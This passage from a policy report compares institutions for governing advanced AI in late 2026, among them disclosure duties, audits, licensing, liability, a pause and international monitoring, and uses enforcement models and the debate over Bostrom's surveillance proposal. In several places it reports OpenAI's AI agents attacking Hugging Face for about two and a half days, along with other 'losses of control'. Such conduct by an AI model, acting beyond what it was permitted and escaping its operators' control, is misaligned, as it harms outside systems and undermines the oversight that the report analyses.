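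Other studies that Levi reviews have mixed results on whether good services create trust. In Zambia, a survey suggested that foreign aid improved relations between citizens and the state, but field experiments in Uganda did not show the same effect. In Bangladesh, telling people about foreign aid improved their view of local government but hardly changed their view of national government. Expectations also affect trust. Rural people with poor services often trusted their government more than people with fairly good services did, apparently because they expected less.

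Performance therefore seems to build acceptance when people notice it, credit the right institution and had not expected better. An agency that prevents disasters will struggle to get its work noticed. From 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's safety data were poor. The drug then caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, so Americans could see what her refusal had spared them. Without those cases, it would have looked like an ordinary delay. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress, and it passed in October 1962.

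### When cheating overloads the regulator

Compliance also adds to capacity, because a regulator with few violators can deal with each of them properly. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) shows this with an example of two people and an enforcer who can punish only one of them. The same reasoning applies to larger numbers of firms.

Suppose ten firms each gain 100 a year by breaking a rule, and the fine is 300. The regulator knows who is cheating but can complete only two investigations a year. A firm profits from cheating if its expected fine is below 100.

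| Firms that cheat | Expected fine with two investigations | Expected fine with four investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 150 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 | 200 |
| 8 | 75 | 150 |
| 10 | 60 | 120 |

With two investigations, a firm that cheats alone is certain to pay 300, so if every firm complies, none wants to start cheating. If all ten cheat, each has a 20 percent chance of a fine and expects to pay 60. Each is still 40 better off than if it complied, so this situation is stable too. The tipping point is six violators, where the expected fine equals the gain from cheating. With fewer violators, cheating loses money and firms stop, while with more, honest firms are tempted to start. Two industries with the same rule, fine and regulator could therefore behave in opposite ways because they started with different numbers of violators.

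If the regulator carries out four investigations a year, cheating no longer pays even when all ten firms do it, because each has a 40 percent chance of a fine and expects to pay 120. Once the firms have stopped cheating, the regulator can go back to two investigations a year, which is enough to deter any one firm from cheating alone. A temporary increase in capacity can thus have a lasting effect.

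A regulator that cannot get more staff can instead announce the order in which it will investigate violators, as Kleiman recommends. The first two firms on the list know they would be caught, so they comply. The next two then know they are first in line, and so on down the list. Kleiman cites HOPE, a strict probation programme in Hawaii, as evidence that schemes built on this principle can work. A later randomised trial of HOPE's approach at four sites on the American mainland found no significant overall fall in rearrests, so its success in Hawaii may have depended on who ran it.

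Honest firms also help. If five of the ten would always comply, at most five could cheat, and each cheater would expect to pay 120. This removes the bad outcome, so goodwill among some firms can have the same effect as two more investigations a year.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Finding the violators.** If the regulator has to inspect two of the ten firms at random, even a lone cheat faces only a 20 percent chance of a fine, and universal compliance collapses. Four random inspections would be enough, but the regulator could never go back to two.
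- **Different gains.** A firm that gains 400 from cheating will pay the fine and carry on.

- **Politics.** Ten firms that profit from cheating have a reason to lobby against a larger regulator. If they all comply, legislators may decide that it has too little to do and cut its budget.

Bond and Hagerty (2009) find that such double outcomes arise naturally when a government sets its enforcement resources in advance and cannot expand them quickly. They also find milder penalties for moderate offences much more useful during what they call a crime wave. A firm that faces the maximum fine for any violation has no reason to choose a less serious violation.

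### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

The most extreme conflict between capacity and acceptance comes from a thought experiment. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines that someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city using materials anyone can buy. He thinks more than one person in a million might want to use it even if they were certain to be caught. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people whom no penalty would deter.

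The state would have to stop them before they acted. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears round the neck. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person, the system would cost a little over $1 trillion a year, which he estimates at less than 1 percent of world output.

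Bostrom expects that most people would support such a system after a few great cities had been destroyed. Before that, the political will might never appear. But the system would take years to build, and there might be only days or hours of warning, so the capacity would have to exist before the event that made it acceptable. He suggests that a state might build the system in advance and leave most of it unused, though he concedes that this too would make oppression more likely. He lists other dangers, including despots whom nobody could overthrow and people too wary to say anything unusual, and does not say whether the benefits outweigh them. He later told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

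Critics doubt that the system would make anyone safer. In an online discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author objects that a state able to see everything might not use that ability to prevent a pandemic, and might even start one to stay in power. He adds that better vaccines or protective equipment could protect people instead. Another participant replies that Bostrom's scenario assumes such defences have failed. This answers the point about vaccines and equipment but not the more serious objection about the state's motives. Governing capacity does not ensure that the people in charge will use it for its intended purpose.

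Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie is a character in a Chinese novel who invites aliens to invade after a totalitarian movement kills her father. If heavy policing radicalises people, the state needs still heavier policing, which radicalises more. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens, but the risk is serious in Bostrom's scenario, where a few more radicalised people could destroy more cities.

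Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is also horrified by the freedom tag but asks whether someone could design surveillance that protects liberty. He has no finished design, but he observes that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and seldom divided the work among bodies with different motives, so there are obvious improvements to try.

A milder version of the conflict arises with chips that would report how developers use them to train AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may resist because a leak could expose their trade secrets, and that a government could misuse the reports to extend its control over the public. It explores designs that would limit both dangers. Monitoring specialised chips is far less intrusive than monitoring people, so the strongest resistance would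 probably come from companies and from armed forces that use the same chips.

### Speed, secrecy and easy rules

Officials can often work faster if they consult nobody. Nidwalden's government saved time that way at Wellenberg, and then lost every important vote on the repository. When a danger is urgent, officials can act first and consult afterwards. The FAA, for instance, can order airlines to fix a dangerous fault at once and take public comments later. Such an order is easier to accept when it is narrow and officials can withdraw it.

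Some secrecy is justified. Inspectors must keep the date of a surprise visit secret, and a regulator that explained in detail how a model helps to make a biological weapon would help others make one. Bostrom points out that it is hard to win public support for measures against such a danger, because officials cannot fully explain it. But officials can usually withhold these details and still publish how many inspections they made, how many companies failed and what happened next, and hiding those results mostly protects the officials themselves.

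Weak rules get high compliance because they require little, as Downs and colleagues argue about treaties. Suppose every firm obeys a rule that cuts its pollution by 5 percent, but only half obey a stricter rule that cuts it by 40 percent. If the firms are the same size, total pollution falls by 5 percent under the first rule and 20 percent under the second.

Starting with a weak rule makes sense if there is a way to strengthen it. The Montreal Protocol first required a partial cut and later a ban. It provided for regular scientific reviews and let members tighten limits on gases already covered without ratifying a new agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable way to add inspections.

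### Finding the binding condition

The binding condition is the one that now limits what an institution can achieve, so that improving the others changes little. The idea has a parallel in development economics. In 2005 Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco advised poor countries to look for the obstacle that most held back their growth instead of attempting every reform at once. A government can do something similar for a regulator:

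1. Decide what the institution should achieve, by when, and who is able to change it.
2. Take its recent failures and find where each one began. Perhaps legislators refused a power, officials missed a violation, or a company ignored an order.
3. Imagine that one condition were fully met while the other two stayed as they are, and estimate how much would improve. Do the same for each of the others.
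4. Choose the condition that would make the most difference, and check whether the remedy would damage another one.
5. Once it has improved, repeat the exercise, because a different condition will probably be binding.

Weak governing capacity clearly limited New York's hiring law. The city already had the rule and the fines but was poor at detecting violations. At Yucca Mountain, the main obstacle was a lack of public acceptance, which more geologists would not have fixed.

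The third step uses a large imagined improvement because small ones can mislead. In the model with ten firms, a third investigation raises the expected fine from 60 to 90, but every firm still cheats. An official who tried it might conclude that capacity was not the problem, when a fourth investigation would have ended the cheating. Two shortages can also limit an institution at the same time, as the lack of engineers and of independent managers did at the FAA before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

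### What to build first

A public institution needs enough acceptance at the start for a legislature to create it and pay its staff. The next priority is usually a small, skilled staff, because people take years to train, while a law can pass within weeks of a disaster. The FDA could use its new powers in 1962 because it already had reviewers. Giving an agency wide duties before it has skilled staff risks overloading it, which can ruin it.

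Regulators should then strictly enforce the few most important rules from the first day. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, show with simple models that when a policy change makes smuggling more profitable, enforcement is more effective before the illegal market grows than after. In the example of the ten firms, two investigations are enough to keep an honest industry honest, but reforming a dishonest one takes four. A regulator that plans to be lenient in its first years, while companies get used to the rules, may need twice the staff later.

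The argument against building capacity early is that governments may misuse it or waste it. A skilled body without legal powers can remain without them for years, as Britain's AI Security Institute has so far. These risks are tolerable for a team that tests products, but much less so for a system that watches people. Before anyone builds such a system, legislators should decide who may use it, for what purpose and who will oversee them, because officials who already have it will have less reason to agree to limits.

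## Which institutions for advanced AI meet the conditions

Most proposals for governing advanced AI use one or more of six institutions: disclosure duties, independent audits, licensing before release, liability for harm, a ban or pause on development, and an international monitoring body. The less restrictive ones could start soon but need skilled people, who are scarce. The more restrictive ones are held back more by the lack of consent from a few powerful politicians than by a lack of public support.

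### The votes in Congress

The leading frontier developers are mostly American, so much depends on Congress. The most detailed bill before it is the FRONTIER Act, which combines disclosure, audits and an emergency power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with two more members from each party (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

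*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Forty-one senators can block most bills, so the Democrats will need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

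President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September, though he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives on the 29th. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, Trump created a task force to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). However many voters want a binding federal law, passing one before his term ends in January 2029 requires either his agreement or a large number of Republicans in Congress voting against him.

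### Disclosure duties

A disclosure law makes developers describe their models, their safety practices and their accidents. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes transparency requirements, which make a company publish information, from reporting requirements, which make it tell only the government. Publication lets outside researchers look for mistakes, while confidential reports can include details that would help a thief or a competitor if published.

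Disclosure requires almost nothing from the public or other states, and developers already write most of the documents. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to publish and follow a safety framework if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The company would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office counts loss of control as such an incident even if no one is hurt, whereas California requires that someone be hurt. Under the Act, OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

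The penalties are also heavier than California's. A company could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, almost 3 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Developers seem willing to accept this kind of rule. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced models send regular reports to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have required roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies, and none of the companies objected to the basic idea. The government dropped the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it, which is a good argument for putting such duties in a statute.

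Governing capacity is the limiting condition here, because officials have to notice when a report is false or incomplete. OpenAI publicly disclosed about a third of the losses of control that it later described to investigators. More technical staff would help officials, and so would company employees who can safely speak up. California's law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence, but a company can break the law without having an incident. A separate bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would forbid companies to punish employees who tell the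 government about a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law.

### Independent audits

In an audit, an outsider checks what the company reports. The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

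The second check is more valuable because a company can faithfully follow a weak framework. It is also harder, because the bill's standard is whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, and there is no agreed method for deciding that.

Audits require developers to open their records and systems to outside verifiers. They require little of the public, which likes the idea of independent experts, and no cooperation from other states. Officials would have to license the verifiers and be able to recognise bad ones.

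Anthropic has been circulating a rival bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. Research groups could then start work without waiting for a new office to approve them. But anybody could set up as an evaluator, and developers could hire the most lenient.

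Licensing alone would not prevent that either. The bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) forbids developers to link an auditor's fee to the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient as in Gujarat.

The bill would have Congress's auditors report annually on how independent the verifiers are. These reports might expose lenient verifiers but would not remove their reason to be lenient. Congress could fairly easily adapt the remedy used in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned and paid centrally, because the bill already charges large developers a fee to fund a public register.

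Audits also lack capacity, and the shortage is partly outside government. Few people can judge a frontier model's safeguards, and most of them work for developers or hope to. The bill allows for this by giving the largest developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier able to take on clients is licensed.

### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it, as with a new medicine. The developer must show that the model is safe enough, and if the regulator makes no decision, the model stays off the market. China has a version of this system for public chatbots, though it mainly checks their content.

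Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's bill goes this far. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. A company that defied a final order for all 90 days could owe $900 million. Companies could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

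Anthropic's bill would make the government prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before it could block a model. AI companies have an obvious interest in such a rule, but it also has a public justification, because a president could use an emergency power to punish a company he dislikes. According to Winter and Bullock, the government already appears to have misused wartime and national security powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. However, a court might need more time to read the evidence than the roughly two and a half days that OpenAI's agents spent attacking Hugging Face. Letting the secretary block a model for a few days before needing a judge's approval would largely address both concerns.

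Licensing and emergency powers also fail in different ways when a regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can evaluate 20 models a year, roughly what the AI Office's safety unit might manage, and developers finish 24. Under licensing, the queue grows by four models a year, and after five years a new model has to wait a year. With emergency powers alone, four models a year are released unexamined. If developers doubled their pace to 48, a licensing office would be 28 models behind by the end of the first year. Customers, companies and ministers would all press it to approve models faster, much as people with AIDS surrounded the FDA's headquarters over a similar queue. Licensing therefore requires patience from the public as well as hard work from officials.

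Winter and Bullock also oppose licensing on the grounds that governments are bad at predicting technology. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made obsolete. The example is stronger evidence against detailed rules than against licensing. A drug regulator does not have to predict which drugs companies will invent, because it examines each one when it arrives.

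The main obstacle to licensing advanced AI in the United States is legislators' refusal to require it. As soon as they relented, the government's limited capacity would become the main obstacle. A law that covered only the three or four most capable models a year would ease both problems, because it would inconvenience fewer people and leave officials more time for each model.

### Liability

Liability lets people sue a developer whose model has harmed them. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, describe harm to outsiders as a failure of bargaining. If everyone at risk from a model could easily negotiate with its developer, they would agree on the safeguards that were worth their cost. Millions of strangers cannot do that, so the law makes the developer compensate those it harms, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful.

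This requires less of officials than any other institution, because nobody has to predict which models are dangerous. Much of the law is already in use. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. California is suing OpenAI, and Florida is trying to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards.

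The weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $10 billion would be an excellent bargain for the world and a loss for the company. (The numbers are invented.)

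Compulsory insurance reduces this gap because insurers charge careless clients more. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, in return for a cap on their liability. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has instead suggested extra damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, so that a developer pays for the risk while it is still solvent.

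Courts are also slow and lack information. A victim has to show which model caused the harm and what its developer did wrong, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Disclosure duties would help, because incident reports give courts some of that evidence. However much courts improved, liability would still be inadequate for a catastrophe, because there might be no survivors to compensate.

### A ban or a pause

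A ban or pause forbids developers from building certain systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the traits listed in the bill are broad enough to cover existing models. If so, the bill would take away a product that half of American adults use, and they would soon complain to their representatives, as drivers did about the seat belt interlock.

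Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), a priority for the next Congress. This should be easier to accept, because users would lose nothing they have now. Britain's fourteen-day limit on embryo research had the same advantage, but it was also easier to define. AI already writes much of the code for the next generation of models, and it is hard to say when this help becomes self-improvement. The forbidden work would also happen inside companies, out of sight. Legislators could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in one training run, but developers would then look for improvements that need less of it.

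A ban demands more of developers than anything else on the list, since improving models is their main business. They have shown some willingness. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models in September. Both acted voluntarily and can resume whenever they like.

Legislators are therefore the first obstacle to a ban. If Congress passed one, the main obstacle would become other countries' unwillingness to comply, because Chinese developers could carry on. An American pause would still be of some use because it would hold back several of the leading companies, but it would become less useful as competitors caught up. A pause lasting years would need a way to check that other countries had stopped too.

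### An international monitoring body

A modest monitoring body would collect reports from governments and companies and publish what it learned about risks. A more ambitious one would send inspectors into data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them to nuclear plants.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, and Finland and Norway have begun an initiative for a monitoring body, but neither body exists yet. The Canadian board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate their financial regulators. If Canada follows that model, the new board could issue warnings and recommendations but could not force anyone to follow them.

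On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 is the right place to seek it because both the United States and China are members, but the group works by consensus, so either can weaken the text. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so a stalled compact could leave Britain's AI Security Institute without legal powers for longer.

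The United States is the main obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. The administration has not clearly changed its position, and it did not sign even the non-binding Paris Call.

The governments most eager for a monitoring body mostly have no frontier developers for it to inspect. American consent would give inspectors access to most of what matters outside China. But AI companies do sell to customers in the willing countries, and governments can regulate those sales. The AI Office can already demand information from any company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union. Other countries could pass similar laws and share what they learned through a common body, which would then know a good deal even if the United States didn't join. It would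 know much less about models that companies use only internally, and the American government might retaliate with tariffs.

### The six compared

| Institution | Heaviest demand | Binding condition in late 2026 | What would change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Officials must check what developers report | Governing capacity | Technical staff and protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent audits | Developers must open their systems to outsiders | Governing capacity, including a shortage of qualified auditors | A regulator that assigns and pays auditors and repeats some of their tests |
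| Licensing before release | Officials must decide quickly and well while the public waits | Acceptance by legislators, then capacity | Licensing only the few most capable models |
| Liability | Courts must trace harm to a developer | Governing capacity of the courts | Incident reports and compulsory insurance |
| Ban or pause | Developers must give up much of their business | Acceptance by legislators, then other states' willingness | A boundary that outsiders can check, at home and abroad |
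| International monitoring body | States must accept outside scrutiny | States' willingness, above all that of the United States | A new American policy, or members that make disclosure a condition of sale |

The table describes the United States, except where countries themselves must comply. Legislators in the European Union have already accepted disclosure duties and a power to restrict sales, so there the limiting condition for both is governing capacity.

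The institutions also depend on one another. Auditors need something to audit, courts need records, and a pause needs monitoring to show whether anyone has broken it. People who agree on this often disagree about what to ask for now. Four strategies are common, and how well each works depends on how fast AI becomes dangerous. In the fast scenario below, some developers have models by the end of 2028 that could cause a catastrophe. In the slow one, this takes until about 2041.

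### Start with what can work now

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act follow this strategy, which assumes that officials learn by running an institution. Officials will write better rules after they have read a hundred incident reports, and legislators find it easier to strengthen an existing agency than to create one. The Montreal Protocol grew stricter in this way.

In the fast scenario, the act's timetable is too slow. Suppose Congress passed the act on 1 July 2027. Officials would have 180 days, until the end of December, to write the main rules. Developers would have to hire their first auditors by July 2028. If the first verifier got its licence at about the same time, the largest developers would have until July 2029 to hire one, six months after the danger had arrived. Only the incident reports, the first audits and the emergency power could help, and the emergency power would help only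 if the secretary was willing to use it.

The slow scenario suits this strategy much better, as long as the law can be tightened. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the minimum standard for safety frameworks by rule. They could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt more companies, but the summary of the bill mentions no power to lower them. Dangerous models will probably become cheaper to build, so some could fall below the thresholds.

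Winter and Bullock give an example of how quickly a threshold can go out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure excludes earlier experiments and equipment, but a threshold that can only rise would still fit worse each year.

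### Build capacity and decide later

Winter and Bullock call their own strategy radical optionality. They start from four assumptions: within ten years, AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did; nobody knows what benefits and dangers it will bring; some government oversight of a technology with military uses is inevitable; and the necessary skills take years to build. They conclude that a government should avoid strict rules for now and prepare to regulate well if it has to.

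The preparation consists of disclosure duties, audits, model testing, better security at AI companies and, above all, hiring. They suggest, for example, a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They would spend almost without limit, arguing that the stakes would justify a measure even if it had a 95 percent chance of being wasted.

The arithmetic is persuasive about spending money freely, since a few billion dollars is little to a large government, but less so about using other resources freely, such as political capital. A senator who uses up favours to get a testing centre funded has fewer left for a law that gives the centre powers. Skilled people are also limited, and an agency that hires faster than it can train may get worse at its work.

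In the slow scenario this is probably the best of the four strategies, because the government learns for years before it commits itself and companies lose very little. If dangerous AI never comes, the public will have paid for experts it did not need.

In the fast scenario, the experts would be ready, but somebody would still have to decide what to do. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdiction. Congress could take months to vote on a warning, even one from the best testing centre in the world.

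One of Winter and Bullock's own suggestions would help with this. Legislators can write rules that take effect only if a specific event occurs, such as independent testers finding that a model can carry out a major cyberattack without human help. Without such triggers, legislators who postpone a decision may never make it. The rules are also easier to agree on beforehand, when no company knows whether it will be the first one affected.

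The main objection to the strategy is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that testing models gives officials little power to oppress people. The second answer is better, because supervision by politicians is itself a risk in the United States, as CAISSI's reported ties to the White House suggest.

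### Demand what the danger requires

Supporters of a ban think the other strategies start with the wrong question. If superintelligent AI could kill everyone, they argue, an institution that cannot prevent that is a failure, however smoothly it runs. They also say that asking for audits leads the public to believe audits can handle the danger. They think advocates should instead say what is needed and try to create the missing conditions. Mill thought advocacy creates such conditions, and politics can change quickly. In an NBC exit poll last month, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

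Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future. They wrote in April 2026, before the summer's break-ins and the election, and the chance has probably risen since. But it is still small, because the president opposes even much weaker rules.

The argument for this strategy is strongest in the fast scenario, where a pause may be the only institution strong enough by 2028. The strategy is also least likely to succeed there, because a pause would require a new American policy, an agreement with China and a way to verify compliance, all within two years. A visible disaster could speed this up, as thalidomide did for drug regulation, but advocates who are counting on one need a finished draft and trained inspectors before it happens.

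In the slow scenario, advocates have time to persuade people, but they also risk being wrong in public. If they warn of catastrophe by 2028 and it has not happened by 2035, fewer people will listen in 2040. A ban adopted early would deprive the public of useful products for years, and voters might repeal it shortly before it was needed.

### Rely on markets and existing law

Supporters of this strategy doubt that governments can foresee what a new technology will need. They argue that strict regulation of nuclear power kept cheap, clean energy off the market, and that people died from the air pollution of the coal plants that ran in its place. Goldstein and Salib point to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society and predicted a crisis that only a radical break could resolve. Markets and elected governments corrected many of those problems in ways nobody had planned, from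 new kinds of jobs to the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib expect the same institutions to manage AI, perhaps with radical updates. Their argument is compatible with new AI laws because they are defending markets and democracy over the very long run.

This strategy does fairly well in the slow scenario because early mistakes are mostly small enough to learn from. Lawsuits reveal what went wrong, insurers learn to price risks, and legislatures correct particular failures.

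Adapting institutions only after problems appear works badly if AI advances quickly. The welfare state took many decades to develop after the first factories opened, and workers suffered a good deal in the meantime. A society also has to survive its errors to correct them. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons and wait for the courts to deal with the results. If AI becomes comparably dangerous, even people who usually trust the market will want a regulator and will regret not having trained one earlier.

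### When the workable institution is too weak

No strategy does well in both scenarios. The fast scenario also exposes a weakness in this report's approach, because an institution can have public acceptance, enough capable staff and companies that comply, and still be far too weak for the danger. Disclosure duties, for example, meet these conditions more easily than a pause does because they change less, but the AI Futures Project thinks safety requires a slowdown of many years.

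The three conditions help predict whether an institution will work as designed, but not whether the design is strong enough. That depends on how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree enormously about that. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the institution that best meets the conditions will be enough.

Rejecting an institution just because it is weak would also be a mistake. Suppose a strong institution would remove 80 percent of the danger but has a 10 percent chance of being created, while a weak one would remove 10 percent and has a 60 percent chance. Working only for the strong one would remove 8 percent of the danger on average, and working only for the weak one would remove 6 percent. If people can pursue both without reducing either one's chances, the average rises to about 13 percent, because the weak one would help in most of the cases where the strong one is never created.

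Whether to pursue both institutions depends on whether the weak one makes the strong one less likely. It might do so by reassuring the public or giving legislators an excuse to move on, but it might also make the strong one more likely by training staff and uncovering incidents that alarm people. With these invented numbers, pursuing both is still the better choice unless it cuts the strong institution's chance from 10 percent to below about 3. If the weak institution removed only 1 percent of the danger, a fall from 10 percent to about 9 would make pursuing both the worse choice.

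The details of a weak law can affect whether stronger rules follow. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would also make an emergency order from the commerce secretary the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A single national rule spares companies from following different rules in different states, and ordinary state laws, like those California is using against OpenAI, would still apply. But Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress after Democrats took full control of six more state governments, so the bill would block one of the likelier routes to stronger rules.

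Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the sponsors' June draft, endorsed the July version after they narrowed its effect on state laws, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. The June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, while the summary of the July bill mentions no end date. The time limit is worth restoring because, once it expired, states could write stricter rules if the federal ones had proved too weak, and Congress would have to look at the evidence again before stopping them.
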